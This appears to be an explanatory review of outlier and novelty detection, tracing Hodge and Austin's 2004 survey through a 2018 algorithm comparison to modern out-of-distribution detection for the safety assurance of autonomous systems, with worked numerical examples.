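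The meta-survey also criticises the usual way of writing such surveys, in which authors sort papers into categories and summarise each one. The summaries go out of date, and sorting by category obscures problems common to many methods, such as the curse of dimensionality. Only two of the 56 surveys properly explain how their authors found and selected papers, and Hodge and Austin's is not one of them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Hodge and Austin left out the local outlier factor on purpose or missed it.

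Grouping methods by what they compute shows how they are related but, according to the meta-survey, gives a fraud analyst little help in choosing between density estimation and reconstruction error. The meta-survey describes classifications based on the kind of anomaly or the characteristics of the data as more useful in practice and easier to update. By that standard, Hodge and Austin's three types have remained more useful than their division by field, because a developer usually knows what labels are available before choosing a method.

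Hodge and Austin call Type 3, which needs only normal examples, "semi-supervised", a name that can now mislead. Semi-supervised learning in the classical sense also uses some labelled outliers, and according to the meta-survey, which cites Ruff and colleagues, even a few can greatly improve detection. A developer who has no labelled outliers and picks a method by this name may find that it requires them.

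### Testing the advice

Hodge and Austin concluded in 2004 that no method suits every problem. In *An Evaluation of Classification and Outlier Detection Algorithms* (2018), they compared six fast algorithms on ten time-series datasets, looking for one that could run in a system that constantly takes in new readings.

Three of the algorithms use decision trees. C4.5 builds a single tree, a random forest combines the votes of many trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. A Bayesian network models how the attributes depend on one another, while naive Bayes treats them as independent within each class. The sixth algorithm is nearest-neighbour voting.

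Hodge and Austin tried the same number of settings for each algorithm. Where a data set had no standard split, they trained on the first 66% of the records and tested on the rest, so that no algorithm could learn from records later than those it was tested on. If the data did not already come as time series, they gave the algorithms windows of 20 time steps.

The outlier scores appear to be the percentage of outliers that each algorithm found. The averages below are calculated from the published results:

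| Algorithm | Average score, all ten sets | Average without the two ozone sets | Sets on which it was best or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 79% | 78% | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | 68% | 2 |
| Random forest | 68% | 85% | 4 |
| Gradient boosting | 62% | 76% | 3 |
| C4.5 | 60% | 69% | 2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 54% | 60% | 0 |

The Bayesian network had the highest average, though it was not the best on any set. The random forest was best on four sets but found no outliers in either ozone set. These two sets are closely related, since one records ozone levels over one hour and the other over eight hours. Without them, the random forest has the highest average by a clear margin.

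The scores on the one-hour ozone set are all multiples of one eleventh, which implies that its 862 test records included 11 outliers. The random forest missed all 11 but classified 98.7% of the records correctly, the same accuracy as labelling every record normal. Naive Bayes found 10 of the 11 but classified only 66.9% of all the records correctly. If both figures come from the same settings, it raised about 280 false alarms. Hodge and Austin gave false alarms less weight because their system could filter them out afterwards. Where a person has to investigate each alarm, naive Bayes might be useless despite its excellent score.

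The paper reports that gradient boosting found none of the outliers in the eight-hour set and was 98.7% accurate, but these two results cannot come from the same run. The scores on that set imply that 34 of its 862 test records are outliers, and an algorithm that misses all 34 can classify at most 96.1% of the records correctly.

Hodge and Austin suspect that the tree-based methods overfitted where outliers were rare. They suggest balancing the training data, limiting the size of the trees or penalising missed outliers more heavily. Nearest-neighbour voting also did badly on the two ozone datasets, finding 3 of the 11 outliers in one and 12 of the 34 in the other. Hodge and Austin had warned in their 2004 survey that voting works poorly when there are few outliers.

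The test is much less informative about novelty detection, because the "outliers" were often ordinary events. If a data set had no outlier class, Hodge and Austin used the class least like the others. In one set it was walking, in another lying down, and in a third a robot retreating. The algorithms were trained on labelled examples of these classes, so this was Type 2 detection. All six detected at least 94% of the cases of lying down, but this does not show whether any of them would have detected a fall. To test for unforeseen events, an experimenter would have to leave a class out of the training data entirely and see whether the method flags it. The meta-survey warns more generally that turning classification data into outlier benchmarks can bias the results.

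Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison in *ADBench*, running 30 algorithms on 57 data sets. Among the unsupervised methods, which use no labels, they found none significantly better than the others. Together, the two studies give the 2004 conclusion good support, at least for Types 1 and 2.

By 2018 Hodge and Austin had found no simple rule for outlier detection, and recommended trying several algorithms on the data in question, starting with random forests and gradient boosting. This advice works for a bank with thousands of confirmed frauds on file, but it is not much help to an engineer who has data only from healthy engines, because without examples of faults the engineer cannot tell which algorithm would detect one.

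## From novelty detection to detecting out-of-distribution inputs

Hodge and Austin warn in a single sentence that a classifier such as a neural network or a decision tree would assign a case from an unseen class to one of the classes it has learned, and so fail to detect the novelty. Suppose a neural network has learned from thousands of labelled examples to tell three makes of bearing apart by their vibration. Given a fourth make, it would label it as one of the three. This failure is now the subject of its own field, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the one that produced the model's training data.

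### A density estimate beside the network

Engineers had trouble showing that a trained neural network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop saw inputs unlike the training data as an important source of error and proposed detecting them. He tested this on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines.

In Hodge and Austin's account, Bishop added a Parzen window to the network. Like a Gaussian mixture, this estimates density from bell curves, but it centres a curve φ on each of the n training examples xⱼ and averages their heights at the new input x:

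p(x) = (1/n) Σ φ(x − xⱼ)

The network produces its output as usual, and the operator distrusts that output if p(x) is low.

If the curve for each of the five healthy vibration readings from 10 to 14 has a standard deviation of 1, the density is 0.198 at 12 and 0.0009 at 17. That is more than 200 times lower, so an operator should be wary of the network's output for 17. But the warning depends on the width of the curves. With a standard deviation of 3, the density at 17 is about a third of that at 12, and a cautiously set threshold might not flag the reading.

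Paven (1996) explains why density is a better test than the simpler check of whether an input lies within the range of the training data. An input halfway between two distant training points can get a worse prediction than one just outside the range. For example, a reading of 16 from the machine that normally reads around 12 or 20 is within the range but halfway between the two usual values.

### Checking the survey's confidence formula

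Training penalises a network's errors mainly where examples are plentiful, so its output can be badly wrong elsewhere with little penalty. Hodge and Austin turn this into a formula for confidence, σ = p(x)^½. The symbol σ usually means an error bar, which should widen where data are sparse, but in this formula it narrows.

The exponent for an error bar follows from a derivation by Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995), a paper that Bishop co-wrote. Their simplest model divides the inputs into bins and predicts the average target value in each. The uncertainty of an average shrinks as the number of examples grows:

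variance = noise variance / (N p(x) V)

N is the number of training examples and V is the volume of the bin, so N p(x) V is the number of examples in the bin. The error bar is the square root of the variance, so it varies as p(x)^(−½). If the density falls by a factor of 100, the error bar should become ten times wider, but the survey's σ becomes ten times smaller. This makes sense if σ is a confidence score, as Hodge and Austin call it, but a developer who used it as an error bar would give the narrowest bars to inputs in the regions of lowest density.

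Williams and colleagues found the inverse relationship in experiments with three regression models and a small neural network, but it holds at best where data are dense. It matters little there, because this variance is only 1% of the noise variance in a bin with 100 examples. The approximation breaks down in sparse regions, where a novelty detector needs it. Williams and colleagues also show that one isolated training example can bring the total variance around it below twice the noise variance, which makes the model highly confident there. A Parzen window is less sensitive to such an example, since one stray among 1,000 examples contributes only one of the 1,000 curves.

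These results are for regression, where the output is a number. Paven found no similar result for classifiers. *Equivalent Error Bars For Neural Network Classifiers Trained By Bayesian Inference* considers one possible equivalent, averaging the class probabilities over many plausible settings of the network's weights, and concludes that the averaged probabilities are not suitably cautious for outlying inputs.

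### What OOD detection adds to Type 3

A Type 3 detector for the bearings could treat all three known makes as one normal class. An OOD detector works with a classifier that must still tell the makes apart while rejecting anything else. Hodge and Austin describe a similar classifier under Type 2, with three normal classes and an abnormal one, but it learns from labelled outliers. An OOD detection system must usually produce the same kind of output after learning only from normal data, as in Type 3. Unlike an ordinary Type 3 detector, it can use the labels of the known classes to help learn which features matter.

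The word "distribution" covers more than one kind of change. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, bring outlier, anomaly and novelty detection into one framework with OOD detection and separate changes in the appearance of inputs from changes in the classes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, adopt this broad view and define the changes using the input x and its label y:

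- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a vision system trained on daytime images starts work at night.
- **Semantic shift:** the labels change. A new class may appear, like the fourth make of bearing, or an existing label may acquire a new definition.

The right response depends on what has changed. A good classifier should still recognise a stop sign at night, but none of the known labels is correct for an input from a new class. If a new safety standard makes a vibration of 14 count as a fault, p(x) stays the same, so a detector that uses only the readings can't find the change.

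Hodge and colleagues also link semantic shift to missing knowledge and covariate shift to noise or ambiguity. Noise is, by definition, the part of the uncertainty that more data cannot remove. The second link therefore suits a blurred road sign but not their own example of night driving, which the developer could fix with more night-time images.

### Confidence as a warning sign

The cheapest OOD detector uses the classifier's own confidence. Most neural classifiers compute a score s for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

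probability of class i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a bearing of the fourth make gets scores of 8, 2 and 1 for the three known makes. The top probability is 2,981 / 2,991, or 0.997, although the bearing belongs to none of them. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the known classes, so they only compare those classes with each other.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) nevertheless found this probability useful in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained classifiers on one data set, mixed its test examples with examples from elsewhere, and ranked them all by top probability. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so high confidence alone did not show that an input was a digit, but real digits usually scored higher still. For a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and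 vehicles, a random test image of that kind ranked above a random photograph of a scene about 95% of the time.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 5 from each bearing score gives 3, −3 and −4 and leaves the top probability at 0.997, but the denominator drops from 2,991 to 20. Liu and colleagues based a detector called the energy score on this denominator. According to Hodge and colleagues, Liu's group showed that the energy score aligns with the density of the inputs, which brings the method back towards Bishop's idea.

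Newer scores have not made the baseline obsolete. Hodge and colleagues report that Averly and Chao compared five such scores on images with covariate and semantic shifts. No score was best for every data set and model, but the plain softmax probability did best overall.

### Can a novel input have high density?

Bishop's check assumes that novel inputs fall where training data are sparse. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained density estimation models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave them photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the training photographs.

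This can happen even with a perfect estimate. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image independently follows a standard bell curve. The image with the highest density is a uniform grey, with every value at 0, and its density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image. In practice, samples from this distribution never look like it, because there are far more ways for the values to vary than for all of them to be near 0.

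In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues themselves proposed flagging images with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones. This catches the grey image but misses a novel image whose density is ordinary. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) instead compares the density with that from a second model of background patterns, so that an image no longer scores highly just because its background is plain.

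Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a deeper objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*: density depends on how the developer represents the data. Suppose a sensor's density is 0.02 at a reading of 1 and 0.001 at a reading of 100, so 100 looks like the outlier. If the developer records the natural logarithm of each reading instead, each density is multiplied by the reading. The densities become 0.02 and 0.1, and now 1 looks like the outlier, even though nothing about the machine has changed. A density threshold therefore relies on a judgement about which measurements matter, which is much easier to make for a few sensors than for thousands of pixels.

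### Old distances on learned features

Many researchers use the network itself for that judgement. A trained classifier turns an image into a shorter list of features, and the detector measures distance or density in the space of those features. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, derive an error bound that rises as the density of training examples in this space falls, and find that the bound strongly predicts where the network is inaccurate.

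The distance measures used in out-of-distribution detection are old. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian to the features of each known class and measure an input's Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest training example, much as Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim did for databases in 2000. The developer still has to choose k. The local outlier factor, which the 2004 survey left out, has also been reused. Hodge and colleagues report that Luan and colleagues applied it to the hidden layers of a network, where it did better than isolation forests, a tree-based alternative.

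These detectors depend on the features the classifier has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier only on known classes does not push it to learn features that expose unknown ones. In their example, a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. A bearing classifier could fail in the same way. If pitch alone distinguishes the three makes, the network's features may not capture loudness. A broken bearing with a familiar pitch would then have ordinary features even at ten times the usual loudness, and no distance measured on those features could reveal it.

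Detectors based on uncertainty can instead mistake an ambiguous known input for a novel one. A known bearing that resembles two makes equally might score 3, 3 and −4, which gives a top probability of only 0.50. The low probability is appropriate, but the bearing isn't novel. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found this confusion in tests that Hodge and colleagues describe. Of 20 detection methods trained with unreliable labels, many could not separate misclassified known images from OOD ones.

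Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers don't remove the mismatch. Their argument implies that reliable detection can't be guaranteed, though a detector can still work well on particular inputs, as the softmax baseline did. A developer can't assume that a detector that works on one set of unfamiliar images will work on another.

### Unfamiliar to the model, or outside the design?

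The 2025 review by Hodge and colleagues asks what a safety engineer can do with such detectors. It starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which an autonomous system is specified to operate and for which its safety is argued. The training data only approximate this domain, so an input can be outside one and inside the other. The review illustrates this with a car's traffic-sign detector:

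| Traffic sign | Within the design domain? | Why the model may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign seen by a car built for Europe | No | The developers never intended the car to meet it |
| A rare sign found in only a few training images | Yes | There were too few examples to learn from |
| A sign the model missed because of its training settings | Yes | The data were available but the training failed |

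The first car should fall back to a safe mode or call for help, the second needs more data, and the third needs retraining. A density estimate on the images might flag the first two signs but could easily miss the third, because the training set may contain many images of it.

An OOD alarm doesn't prove danger either. A detector may flag a stop sign at night that the classifier still reads correctly, and a car that brakes hard at every alarm could cause an accident. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, 20 of them unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The detector will raise 19 correct alarms and 499 false ones. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying the detection rate and false-alarm rate in advance, since developers can't measure whether they have met a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

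Hodge and Austin also distinguish *filters*, which are part of the model, from *wrappers*, which add a second algorithm around it. The softmax baseline is a filter. It takes little compute, but its performance depends on the classifier's. A wrapper can be more independent of the classifier, depending on its inputs. Bishop's Parzen window would count as a wrapper, and because it used the network's inputs, poor learned features could not affect it. A Mahalanobis detector on learned features is also a wrapper by this definition, but it would miss the loud bearing, as the classifier would.

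### Reinforcement learning and the three types

The review groups detectors as unsupervised, supervised and semi-supervised, which closely matches Types 1, 2 and 3. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Even the wording is similar. Type 1 in the 2004 survey worked with "no prior knowledge of the data" and flagged "the most remote points", while unsupervised learning in the 2025 review needs "no prior knowledge of the data" and its detectors "pinpoint remote data points".

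The 2004 scheme fits some OOD detectors poorly. The review defines supervised detectors as those trained on examples labelled in-distribution or OOD, then lists the softmax baseline among them. That baseline needs labels for the known classes but no OOD examples. It would be closer to Type 3 under the 2004 definitions, with the normal data divided into classes.

Reinforcement learning has no such labels. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid from left to right, past a wall, and then tested it with the start and goal sides swapped. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement between several estimates of how much reward an action would bring. When the estimates came from ten output heads trained on different samples of the agent's experience, disagreement was higher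 in the swapped grid throughout training, so a threshold could have detected the change. Estimates from one network with random units switched off sometimes disagreed less in the swapped grid. Results from one simple grid are weak evidence that either method would work for a robot among people. Hodge and colleagues consider both ways of approximating uncertainty inadequate for most safety-critical systems in operation.

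### Influence on OOD research

Sedlmeier and colleagues also show how an idea from the 1990s reached OOD research without the 2004 survey. They base their method on the link between uncertainty and density, which they trace through a 1996 thesis by Qazaz to Bishop, whose work the survey also drew on. They cite the 2014 review by Pimentel and colleagues for earlier work on novelty detection, but not Hodge and Austin. This is only one paper, so it doesn't establish what the rest of the field read.

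Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance are both older than the survey, and researchers could have learned them from many other sources, so their return is not evidence of the survey's influence. The firmest connection is that Hodge is an author of both the survey and the 2025 review. The review lists general surveys of outlier detection among works that cover "some aspects of OOD detection", and notes that they do not focus on safety assurance or the life cycle of a system.
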